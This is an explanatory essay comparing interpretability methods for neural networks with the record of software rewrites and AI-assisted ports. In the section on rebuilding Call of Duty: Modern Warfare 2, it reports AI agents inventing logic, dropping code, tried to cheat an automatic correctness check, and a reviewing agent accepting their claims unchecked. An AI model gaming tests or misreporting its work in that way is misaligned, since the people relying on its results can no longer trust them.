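# Interpreting trained neural networks or replacing them with transparent designs: what software rewrites suggest

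## What it means to explain a trained model or to replace it

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs, in terms that a person can follow. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

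Researchers have tried to close that gap either by building tools that explain the finished model without changing it, or by training a different kind of model whose workings are readable from the start. Programmers face a similar choice when they inherit a working program that nobody fully understands. They can study it and mend it in place, or write a new one. Programmers have been making that choice and recording the results for decades, while readable language models have been tried for only a few years, so the older record is worth checking for lessons that carry over.

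### Inside a language model

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. It computes these scores by arithmetic on lists of numbers, using multipliers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The trained model consists of the weights that remain after an enormous number of these steps.

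The arithmetic itself is simple. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the hidden state, which then passes through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at each token position. Every layer makes two additions:

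*new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output*

Each layer adds to the hidden state, which specialists call the residual stream, instead of overwriting it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) therefore compares the hidden state to a shared memory.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the hidden state at every position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the current hidden state. Sawant and Krejčí use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". An early head has already stored,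 at the position of "Sally", that the previous word was "Aunt". A later head matches the new "Aunt" with that stored information and copies "Sally" forward, which raises the score for "Sally". The two heads form a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, this circuit suffices for the behaviour in a two-layer attention-only model. Larger models use more complicated versions.

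The other half of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, whose entries are called neurons. It then applies a simple function to each entry (the original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. After the last layer, another matrix turns the hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities.

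### Why the numbers are hard to read

Anyone who has a network's weights can print every weight and every intermediate number, but the printout doesn't include labels for what they represent. Attaching labels would be easy if each neuron stood for one thing, but often a neuron stands for several. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

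The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small networks, the smallest of which stores more than one feature in a single number.

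Suppose two features, "French text" and "mentions a dog", have to share one neuron, which for simplicity can take negative values. French text adds 1 to it and a dog subtracts 1. A later layer can then read a positive value as French and a negative value as a dog. This fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two contributions cancel and leave the neuron at zero, as it would be for a text with neither feature. If each feature independently appears in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in one text out of ten thousand. If the neuron were instead reserved for French and the network always answered "no dog", it would be wrong for one text out of a hundred.

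Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the general case. If each feature occurs with probability *p*, sharing gives a total expected squared error of 2*p*², against *p* for the reserved neuron, so sharing has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and far lower when features are rare. In the same example, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers nearly all the variation in both features once they are rare, while the best purely linear decoder never recovers more than half. Tools for reading networks that rely on a simple linear test can therefore score poorly on a feature that is present and usable.

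Networks with more dimensions can pack features in more complex ways. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of them.

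It is less certain how much of this happens in large language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Mixed neurons are well documented, but they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe the simplest one, which is rotation. If two features have a neuron each and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although nothing is crowded and no information is lost. The cause matters because a rotation can in principle be undone afterwards, whereas crowding leaves real interference between features. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as permitted by ordinary architectures rather than inevitable, which is a large part of the motive for building models differently.

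### Retrofit, replacement and conversion

A retrofit uses added tools to explain a finished model without changing its weights, which the research literature calls post-hoc interpretability. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the model's hidden state into a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Sawant and Krejčí describe the wider aim as reverse-engineering learned parameters into algorithms or pseudocode.

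A replacement is a newly trained model whose readable parts are part of its computation. Such models are usually called "inherently interpretable" or "intrinsic". Designers may change only one component. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reviews work that swaps a standard part for one that is legible by construction. Designers may also change the whole process of making a model, as in the recipe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which alters the data, architecture, optimization and evaluation.

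Conversion lies between explaining a trained model and replacing it. It changes the model, by training it further or rewriting its weights, to make it easier to interpret.

Almost any method can be called interpretable, so distinguishing retrofits from the other approaches requires a test. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, defines a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path that computes the output, so that editing them changes the output. A sparse autoencoder attached to an ordinary model fails this test because the model produces the same text whatever happens inside the autoencoder, unless a researcher deliberately splices the autoencoder's output back into the model. A concept bottleneck model passes because it first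 predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them, so a person who corrects a concept changes the answer. Converted models generally pass too, since their readable parts compute the output. They differ from replacements in how they were made.

The test is based on a component's location, which leaves some cases unsettled. Ordinary neurons also lie on the path to the output, so an ordinary model fails only as long as people cannot interpret its neurons. Hybrids are harder to classify. Some concept bottleneck models add a side channel, a second route to the output that carries unlabelled information, because relying on the named concepts alone reduces accuracy too much. Gao and colleagues still count these models as intrinsic, while granting that they give up some fidelity for capability. That classification seems fair, but a model could meet it even if most of its prediction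 came through the unlabelled route.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, trace the dispute to two beliefs. Advocates of intrinsic models hold that only a model designed for explanation can be explained, and that such a model need not perform worse. Advocates of post-hoc methods hold that black boxes can be explained, even if doing so is hard, and that they will remain more widely useful. Madsen and colleagues criticize the record of both sides. Against post-hoc methods, they cite probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to find properties such as grammatical categories in a network's internal numbers. Probes on untrained networks have found correlations as high as those on trained ones. Against intrinsic models, they object that designers often make only part of the model readable. Neural module networks, for instance, answer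 a question by assembling a small program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). Anyone can follow the program, but each of its three steps is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

Gao and colleagues sort the intrinsic designs for language models under five principles:

- Functional transparency means building the model from operations whose mathematics a person can inspect, as in an additive model that sums one plottable curve for each input.
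- Concept alignment ties internal variables to concepts that people already have names for, which is what a concept bottleneck does.
- Under representational decomposability, the designer divides the hidden state into separate parts, so that a person can change one factor, such as a single sense of a word, without disturbing the others.
- Explicit modularization splits the network into distinct modules, with a router that selects which of them process each input.
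- Latent sparsity induction keeps a more or less standard transformer and pushes most of its weights or activations to zero in training, in the hope that small, separate circuits form.

These overlap, and none of them guarantees a readable result. Mixture-of-experts models, now common, already have modules and a router, but their designers usually tune the routing to spread the load evenly, without regard to meaning. Sparsity can also fall short. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt, the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that a few dominate. More neurons became readable, but the suppressed ones still weakly carried many mixed features, and a later normalization step could amplify them again.

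### Four measures

Gao and colleagues report that the field has no agreed metrics for intrinsic interpretability, and sparsity or modularity alone is a poor measure of what a person can understand. Four measures make the machine-learning cases comparable.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. To test a claim that a certain attention head supplies "Sally", a researcher can replace that head's output with its average value, or with its output on a different text, and see how far the score for "Sally" falls. Barez and colleagues formalize this effect as the change in a performance score after the replacement, then check across many inputs whether the importance a method assigns to each part agrees with the measured effects. A known weakness of the test is that many behaviours run through redundant pathways, so removing a part that contributes may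 change very little. It is still far better than judging by eye, because, as Madsen and colleagues stress, a false explanation can be entirely convincing when nobody knows in advance what the true one looks like.

Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. An explanation can be perfectly faithful about one head and silent about everything else. For tools that rebuild a model's internal numbers out of readable features, Barez and colleagues give a formula, loss recovery:

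*(loss with the rebuilt numbers − loss with the numbers knocked out) ÷ (original loss − loss with the numbers knocked out)*

Suppose the original loss is 3.0, knocking out a layer raises it to 5.0, and the rebuilt version gives 3.2. Recovery is then 90 percent. If the knockout had raised the loss to 9.0, the same rebuilt version would score about 97 percent, so a high figure means little without its baseline. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour under study, which may itself be a small part of what the model does.

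The compute multiplier is how many times as much computation a design needs as an ordinary model to reach the same pretraining loss, the average error of its next-word predictions. A retrofit has a multiplier of one by definition, since the model doesn't change, though the tools and the analysis still cost money. For a replacement, the multiplier can decide whether the design is practical. Gao and colleagues list training cost among the open problems. They also list scale, because most intrinsic designs have been tested only in small or medium-sized models.

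The path from existing models is what it takes to get from a network already in use to a readable version. A retrofit keeps the existing network, a conversion requires some further training or direct edits to the weights, and a replacement usually requires training from scratch. Madsen and colleagues observe that businesses, including insurers and lenders, mostly rely on post-hoc explanations because they lack the expertise to develop interpretable models and use off-the-shelf pretrained ones.

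## Netscape and the case against rewriting software from scratch

A big rewrite means discarding a working program and building its successor from scratch. The best-known warning against it is *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), an essay by the software developer Joel Spolsky about Netscape, whose Navigator browser had dominated the early web. Spolsky called Netscape's rewrite the "single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". Programmers still cite the essay in arguments about rewriting, although Netscape's history supports Spolsky's case less clearly than they tend to assume.

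### The rewrite, 1998 to 2000

Netscape released version 4 of its browser in 1997. At the end of March 1998 it published the source code and invited outside programmers to help develop it through a project called Mozilla. The company first planned to build version 5 on the existing code. According to *Netscape Bites Bullet* in A List Apart, that browser would have shipped much sooner than a rewritten one, but would have been little better than version 4 at supporting web standards, the shared rules for how browsers display pages. Netscape's engineers were already writing a new layout engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. A pressure group called the Web Standards Project campaigned for the company to use it.

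On 26 October 1998, Brendan Eich, Mozilla's technical head and the inventor of JavaScript, announced in *development roadmap* (1998) that the project would immediately stop coordinated work on its old layout engine and user interface. He argued that the features web developers most wanted had been hard to add to the old code, and that the new engine could already display hundreds of popular sites. The plan kept most of the modules that worked behind the scenes. Fifteen years after Mozilla's founding, though, Eich called the rewrite "near-total" and named only two parts that survived, the JavaScript engine and a library for running on different operating systems.

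AOL, which had bought Netscape in the meantime, released the rewritten browser as Netscape 6 on 14 November 2000. Version 5 never appeared. Netscape had kept issuing small updates to the old browser, up to version 4.76 according to CNET's *Netscape 6 finally ships after 32-month gestation*, but users had waited about three and a half years for a major release.

BetaNews' *Netscape 6 Released to Mixed Reviews* (2000) gathered first reports that the browser was much faster and less buggy than its previews. Later judgements were harsher. Heid tested it on a Mac for *Netscape 6 Laden With Design Flaws* (2000) and found that it took 13 seconds to start, while Internet Explorer 5 took less than 4. It also needed about twice as much memory as Internet Explorer and sometimes crashed. Heid did credit the new layout engine, Gecko, with better support for standards. At the Massachusetts Institute of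 Technology, Ridgway announced that the browser was "NOT ready for use" (*Netscape 6 Announcement*, 2000). Testers there couldn't use it to obtain new personal security certificates, save a page as text or download several files at once by FTP, an older file-transfer method.

### Spolsky's argument and the second-system effect

Spolsky generalizes from Netscape to all large commercial programs. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

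1. Reading code is harder than writing it, so programmers think old code is worse than it is.
2. Much of the apparent clutter in old code consists of fixes for faults that emerged only in real use.
3. A rewrite throws those fixes away, and the new team, which often consists of different people, has no reason to expect to do better.
4. Until the new version is ready, the company has only the old one to sell, which gives competitors two or three years.
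5. Programmers can repair what is really wrong with old code, such as poor structure, slow parts or ugly style, without discarding the program.
6. Therefore, a company should not rewrite a large commercial program from scratch.

Spolsky illustrates this clutter with a two-page function that only has to display a window. One odd-looking addition handles computers without Internet Explorer, another handles low memory, and another handles a user who pulls out the floppy disk halfway through. Each fix may be a single line, but finding the fault took weeks of real use.

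A company that can afford to keep developing its old program during a rewrite gives its competitors less time and avoids the worst of the danger. Microsoft tried to rewrite Word for Windows from scratch, in a project called Pyramid, and gave up. It had never stopped developing the old Word, so it still had a product to ship, and Spolsky considers Pyramid a financial disaster but not a strategic one.

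Spolsky's premise most open to dispute is that programmers could have repaired the old code. His evidence is his own experience of spending several months reorganizing a program called Juno without adding bugs. People who knew Netscape's code disagreed. Eich had concluded that the old layout engine was holding the project back. After the launch, Spolsky (2000) reported in *Netscape Goes Bonkers* that Lou Montulli, one of the original Navigator programmers, agreed with him and named the rewrite as a major reason for resigning.

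Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described a different danger in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Designers keep their first system simple because they know they are inexperienced, and save their more ambitious ideas for later. They then put all those ideas into their second system, which becomes bloated. Brooks called this the second-system effect. A designer's second system need not replace the first, but writers on rewriting now apply the idea to replacements. Roaming Pigs' *The Rewrite Trap*, for instance, warns of architects who, freed from the old system's constraints, build in every feature on the wish list.

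Netscape's rewrite fits that description fairly well. Besides the new engine, Eich's roadmap called for new mail and news programs, a new page editor and ways to script every useful part of the browser. The programmers also built their own buttons and menus instead of using the operating system's, and added interchangeable visual themes. In December 1998, according to *Gecko Changes Everything*, Netscape was handing out a browser built on the new engine that fit on a single floppy disk, but Netscape 6 was a 28-megabyte download. Eich later regretted the excessive abstraction in Gecko's early code, which programmers spent years removing.

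### Five ways a rewrite can fail

Explanations of failed rewrites tend to run several mechanisms together, but a project can suffer from one and avoid the others.

Programmers may lose undocumented fixes when they rewrite software. Montulli told Spolsky about a former employee who was rewriting Netscape's FTP code. The original programmers had taken three years to make it work with 60 types of server, and their 5,000 lines "may have looked ugly, but at least they worked". Anyone who starts again without studying those lines has to work out how to support the 60 types again.

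The old system also keeps changing while its replacement is being built. An engineer who writes as jmmv and worked on storage systems at Google gives an example. Suppose a service answers half of its requests within 100 milliseconds and all but the slowest one percent within 500. A proposed redesign would cut the first figure to 30 and leave the second at 500. If engineers meanwhile tune the old service to 70 and 300, the redesign would make the slowest requests slower than users have come to expect, so its planners must aim for a higher standard than the one they designed for.

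Users get little or nothing from a big rewrite until it is finished. By July 2000, work on Netscape's new engine, Gecko, had gone on for eighteen months or more without helping users of the existing browser. In an open letter to Netscape that month, The Web Standards Project (2000), which had campaigned for Gecko, still admired Netscape's decision to use it but complained that users were "stuck with Navigator 4", whose support for standards it called "atrocious".

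Planners also underestimate the work. Mozilla promised the new engine "later this year" on its *nglayout project* page, which is undated but apparently from 1998. In June 1999, Wonko42, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, passed on a report that version 5 would ship that December (*AOL Considers Ending Mozilla?*). Eich later wrote that anyone sane could have foreseen in October 1998 that a good browser would take three or four years. Yet his own roadmap, though explicitly not a schedule, had presented the major tasks as work for "the next few months".

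New code brings new bugs, which can do more harm than the same number of old ones because users have already found ways around the old ones. New code may also lack functions that people rely on. eWeek's *Netscape 6 is put through (Web) mill* praised the browser's compliance with standards but ruled it out for corporate use because it did not support LDAP, a protocol that companies use for shared directories.

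### The FBI's Virtual Case File

Most available accounts come from participants in failed rewrites and people who sell alternatives to rewriting. The FBI's Virtual Case File is better documented because the Justice Department's inspector general audited it.

In June 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to modernize its investigative software. It originally planned to give the existing case-management system a web interface. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided to build an entirely new system and finish it sooner. SAIC delivered a first version in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it because it didn't work as a system or meet the requirements. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005) put the cost at $170 million, up from a planned $119.2 million.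 After more than three years of work, agents were still using the old system and paper files.

FBI officials told senators that the project had probably failed and had wasted $104 million, according to Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005). Redmond Channel Partner's *FBI Computer Project May Hit $500 Million* (2006) reported that Director Robert Mueller cancelled it in 2005 and announced a successor, Sentinel, to be built in phases.

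The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found many causes. The FBI never settled its requirements, and one project manager estimated that the scope of the wider modernization programme had grown by about 80 percent. SAIC's side complained of 1.3 change requests a day, according to Nextgov's *Mueller* (2005). The contracts set no firm milestones and no penalties for missing them. Fifteen people had held key management posts in about three years. Because the FBI had no overall plan of its own systems, it had to reverse-engineer them to find out what they could do. Outside engineers identified 37 basic design flaws. In one case, a backup server sat directly below the server it was backing up, so a spilled can of soda could disable both.

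Inspector General Glenn Fine (2005), in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project*, told the Senate that the main responsibility lay with the FBI, which admitted to "runaway scope". The project's shifting requirements, optimistic schedule and poorly understood old systems match common explanations of why rewrites fail. But it also had weak contracts and constant turnover of managers, which would endanger any large software project, so the audit can't show how much of the loss came from the decision to start over.

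### How much of Netscape's fall the rewrite explains

Netscape was losing users to Microsoft well before October 1998, though Spolsky blamed the rewrite for the company's collapse in the market. The earliest figures come from the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, as published by the Justice Department (2006). ClickZ's *AdKnowledge* reported counts based on online advertisements. InternetNews' *IE Increases Browser Share Lead* (1999) and Redmond Channel Partner's *WebSideStory* (2002) both used data from StatMarket, which measured website visits.

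| Date | Netscape's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | Justice Department |
| November 1997 | 55% | Justice Department |
| January 1998 | 62% | ClickZ |
| July 1998 | 51% | ClickZ |
| November 1998 | 45% | ClickZ |
| August 1999 | 25% | InternetNews |
| August 2001 | 13% | Redmond Channel Partner |
| August 2002 | 3.4% | Redmond Channel Partner |

These services measured different things, so the apparent rise at the end of 1997 is probably an artefact, but the falls within each series are informative. Netscape lost at least 25 percentage points in under two years while it was still developing the old code and Microsoft was giving Internet Explorer away with Windows. It lost another 11 points in the first half of 1998. The rewrite can't explain either loss. It may well have worsened the later decline, but nobody knows how many users a version 5 built on the old code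 would have kept. The decline continued after the new browser arrived.

Netscape also had organizational problems. Jamie Zawinski, a longtime Netscape engineer and founding member of Mozilla, resigned on 1 April 1999 and argued that version 5 should have shipped within six months of the source code's release, as Festa (1999) reported. The Register (1999) also quoted Zawinski's remark that "the more people involved, the slower and stupider their union is".

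The new code eventually succeeded under another name. In *Mozilla 2*, Eich writes that the release of Mozilla 1.0 in June 2002 won back the reputation lost through Netscape 6 and made possible Firefox, which took off in 2004. Eich concluded that the rewrite "hurt Netscape but helped Mozilla". Mozilla was an open-source project with no market position to defend, and AOL later gave it $2 million to set up a foundation, so it could survive a delay that a company competing with Microsoft could not. Mozilla's programmers revised much of the code after 1.0, but always incrementally, and Eich still ruled out another big rewrite in Spolsky's sense for the next version.

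Netscape itself had carried out one successful rewrite. In 1996 Eich was maintaining the browser's JavaScript engine alone and had knowingly taken shortcuts in its first year. He stayed at home for two weeks and rewrote it as SpiderMonkey, one of the two components that later survived the big rewrite. The conditions were unusually favourable because Eich had written the old code himself, so little knowledge could be lost, and the job was small enough to finish before the requirements changed. He also rewrote only one component, which is consistent with Spolsky's argument.

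Other engineers defend rewrites under stricter conditions. For jmmv, a rewrite is justified only when the old system's architecture can't meet new requirements. In *SRE School*, Millikin lists several signs that code should be rewritten, including that a competent engineer has tried to improve it and failed for technical reasons, and that nobody understands how it should behave. If programmers just don't know what the code currently does, Millikin says, they can write tests that record its behaviour and then improve it safely. Millikin also gives a blunter account of Netscape's history, in which the company wrote a dreadful browser and then spent three years writing another. Millikin concludes that a rewrite is a good idea if the new version will be better, though that is hard to know in advance.

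### Where the failure rates come from

Opponents of rewriting often claim that 70 or 90 percent of rewrites fail. Neither figure appears to come from a count of rewrites.

*Did you know that 70% of software manual rewrites fail?*, published by GAP, a company that sells automated code conversion, gives no source for the figure in its title. The statistics just below the title come from the Standish Group, a research firm. They cover 3,555 software projects with labour costs of at least $10 million, with no separate figure for rewrites. Of these projects, 6.4 percent succeeded, 52 percent ran late, went over budget or disappointed users, and 41.4 percent were abandoned or restarted. Roaming Pigs has 90 percent in its headline, also without a source. The nearest support it offers is a claim, credited to the consultancy McKinsey, that 70 percent of "transformation efforts" fail, and it adds that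 full rewrites do worse.

Reliamag looked for the source of the McKinsey figure. A 2015 McKinsey article gave none, and a 2020 McKinsey article cited a *Forbes* column and the 2015 article. The oldest version Reliamag found dates from 1993, when the management writers Michael Hammer and James Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50 to 70 percent of attempts to redesign business processes fell short. Hammer later denied that such projects had any inherent failure rate. Reliamag found no proof that the later figures came from that estimate. Hughes reviewed five published versions of the claim in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* and found no valid and reliable evidence for it.

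Other estimates of the failure rate vary with the question. Gartner's *What is the failure rate of legacy system modernization projects* polled 195 people, of whom 59 percent put the rate at their own organization between 10 and 30 percent and only 1 percent put it above 70. But modernization includes much besides rewriting, and the respondents were judging their own employers. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* uses a "conservative" 5 percent for software projects in general, counting only those that organizations abandon before or shortly after delivery.

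Many banks and governments run software on mainframes, which are large central computers. The research firm Gartner forecasts that more than 70 percent of the projects begun in 2026 to move software off mainframes will fail because their planners overestimate generative AI, CIO Dive reported. Gartner (2026) recommends that many of the organizations involved use AI to modernize the software where it is.

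A reliable estimate of how often rewrites fail would require a sample chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, a single definition of failure, and a comparison group of similar programs that programmers improved in place. None of these figures meets that standard. Famous cases can't replace such a sample, because people write about disasters more readily than about successful rewrites.

Simon Willison (2026), an experienced programmer, describes how rewrites typically stall in *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*. A company declares its old system beyond repair and assigns a team to replace it. The old system still runs the business and needs new features, but its programmers do as little as possible because they expect it to disappear. The new team starts quickly, then discovers that nobody fully understands what the old system does. After months or years, managers demand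 a release, and the team launches the new system for a few functions. The company now has two systems, with most of the new one's code idle, and it keeps both if priorities change.

Willison would instead add as many automated tests as possible to the old system and then try to improve it in targeted steps. Willison expects this to work more often than starting again, but calls that a hunch.

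## Replacing software piece by piece, and how AI has changed the cost of rewriting

The usual alternative to a big rewrite is incremental refactoring, in which programmers improve or replace a program in small steps while it stays in use and behaves as before. Users benefit from each step as soon as it is finished, and a failed step wastes little work. Programmers need an equivalence check, which tests whether the new version behaves like the old one. In 2026, AI made writing code far cheaper, and these checks now largely determine which programs people can afford to rewrite.

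### How gradual replacement works

The best-known pattern is named after the strangler fig. Fowler explains in *Strangler Fig* that this vine sprouts in a nook of a tree and grows down to the ground, and the tree inside it may eventually die. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes the software version as a cycle in which a team builds a new component, reroutes traffic to it, retires the old one, and starts on the next.

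Suppose a public library wants to replace an old program that handles loans, reservations and overdue fines. Its programmers first look for a job they can separate from the rest. Calculating fines is a good candidate if every other part of the program gets fines by calling the same function, which takes the details of a loan and returns an amount.

Next they record what the function does, using what the programmer Michael Feathers calls characterization tests. His *Characterization Testing* describes writing a test with a dummy answer and running it to find the actual one. A programmer at the library tests a book that is ten days late, with zero as the dummy. The test fails and displays $1.80, so the programmer replaces the zero with $1.80. At the published rate of 20 cents a day the fine would be $2.00, but the old code doesn't charge for Sundays, when the library is closed. Further tests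 reveal a maximum fine of $10, and a fine of minus 40 cents for a book returned two days early.

The negative fine is surely a mistake, but the programmer records it too. Feathers argues that programmers need to know when they are changing existing behaviour, whether or not they think it is right. Some other part of the library's program may depend on the mistake. Feathers (2002) had earlier called such a set of tests a "test covering", which holds behaviour fixed so that programmers can make one change at a time. Writing the tests also reveals the undocumented fixes that big rewrites tend to lose.

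The programmers then write a new fines function and put a switch at the boundary. At first the switch sends every request to both functions, gives the staff the old function's answer and logs any difference, which may reveal a case nobody thought to test. After a month without differences, the switch starts returning the new function's answer. The programmers delete the old function and move on to reservations. Stored records need similar care, and in Microsoft's guide to the pattern the new system writes to both databases for a while and keeps reading the old one to check that they agree.

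The switch and the double record-keeping add work, because they are temporary code that somebody has to write, maintain and remember to remove. Some programs also have no convenient boundary. Feathers thinks the hardest part is untangling a piece of code from its surroundings well enough to test it alone.

### Android's switch to Rust

Google has used a gradual approach to reduce memory-safety errors in Android, its phone operating system. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. A program may write past the end of a list or keep using memory it has already given up, and attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to run their own code. According to Android's documentation, these errors had been the top contributor to its vulnerabilities since the first release. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler that rejects most code with these errors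 before it can run.

Google left most of the old code alone and tried to prevent errors in new code by writing more of it in Rust and other memory-safe languages. By its own count, memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20 percent for the first time. That figure came out in November, but Vander Stoep expected the full-year figure to be similar because Android's standard window for patching flaws is 90 days.

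The errors fell this far even though most of the code that contained them stayed in place. Google's explanation is that old code becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, so new or recently changed code is the most dangerous. Suppose a system has 100 hidden memory flaws, engineers remove a fifth of them each year, and new code adds 20 a year. The total stays at 100. If new code stops adding flaws, the total falls to 80 after one year, 64 after two and 33 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Rewriting the oldest code first would have focused the most work on the code with the fewest flaws left.

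Android therefore follows only part of the strangler fig pattern. Google adds new code around the old but doesn't need to retire the old code to get most of the benefit.

Google (2025) also reported that its Rust code had a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities for its size than its C and C++ code. According to a summary of *Rust in Android* on the Privacy Guides forum, engineers were four times less likely to undo a change written in Rust, and spent 25 percent less time reviewing it. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections in sections marked "unsafe", and Google found a serious flaw in one such section of an image decoder. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw could have let attackers run code remotely, but that Google caught it before public release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have made the flaw impossible to exploit.

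Scudo's role shows why it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Rust. Google was strengthening Android's other defences during the same years, and there was no comparison version of Android that kept using C++ for new code. Memory-safety vulnerabilities could also have become a smaller share of the total because other kinds became more common, but by Google's earlier counts their number did fall, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. The thousandfold difference is based only on known flaws, and may partly reflect which engineers chose Rust and what they used it for. There is good evidence that Android became safer without a big rewrite, but weaker evidence of how much each measure contributed.

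### Rebuilding games from their machine code

Game companies normally sell only the finished program, which a compiler has translated from source code into machine instructions. Hobbyists have long tried to reverse that translation so they can repair old games, modify them or run them on new machines. In matching decompilation, they write source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same machine instructions. Willison (2025) described how Chris Lewis was using Anthropic's Claude to do this for *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game.

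By October 2026 the work had become much faster. The administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracks such projects, who goes by Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). With models such as GPT-6 Astra, one person could now do what had once required a team with different skills. Encounter complained that newcomers were taking volunteers' unfinished work, completing it with AI and rushing out barely functional versions. The site disabled its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but kept tracking existing ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

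TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives three reasons for the speed-up. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the headlines, so AI was often completing the last part of the work. The tools for taking programs apart had also improved. Finally, in matching decompilation, a computer can compare the new program with the original byte by byte, so an AI agent can keep trying for hours until they match, without a person checking each attempt.

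Maurice Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes rebuilding a popular shooter without a set of correct answers to check the new code against. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. In the first month, three AI agents rewrote the game's functions and a fourth reviewed their work. They completed about 80 percent of the game. The rebuilt game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was very readable.

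It was also wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts they judged unnecessary. They had replaced simple reads from memory with table lookups that took orders of magnitude more computation. The reviewing agent let much of this through because Heumann's team had never defined what counted as correct. The team also wanted a more modern game, so a departure from the original wasn't necessarily a mistake. When a worker agent justified a change in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the justification without checking the original.

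Heumann's team postponed the modernization and added an automatic pass-or-fail check that compared each function with the original. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99 percent of the game's functions were present and 83 percent matched byte for byte, and Heumann said the game was fully playable. Heumann estimated the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or more than $200,000 without them.

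### Porting Bun and Ladybird

Programmers who own a program's source code may want to port it, which means moving it to another language. One of the largest documented AI-assisted ports is of Bun, a program that developers use to build and run JavaScript applications. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because it mixed automatic and manual memory management. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that moving it to Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could neither fix bugs nor add features. Like Spolsky, Sumner thought a rewrite by hand was not worth that much lost work.

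Sumner instead used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner.) The port was all at once, but Sumner kept Bun's existing design and had the AI translate it as literally as possible:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, then had Claude work out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
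2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, two further copies looked for errors. These reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning.
3. The agents fixed about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

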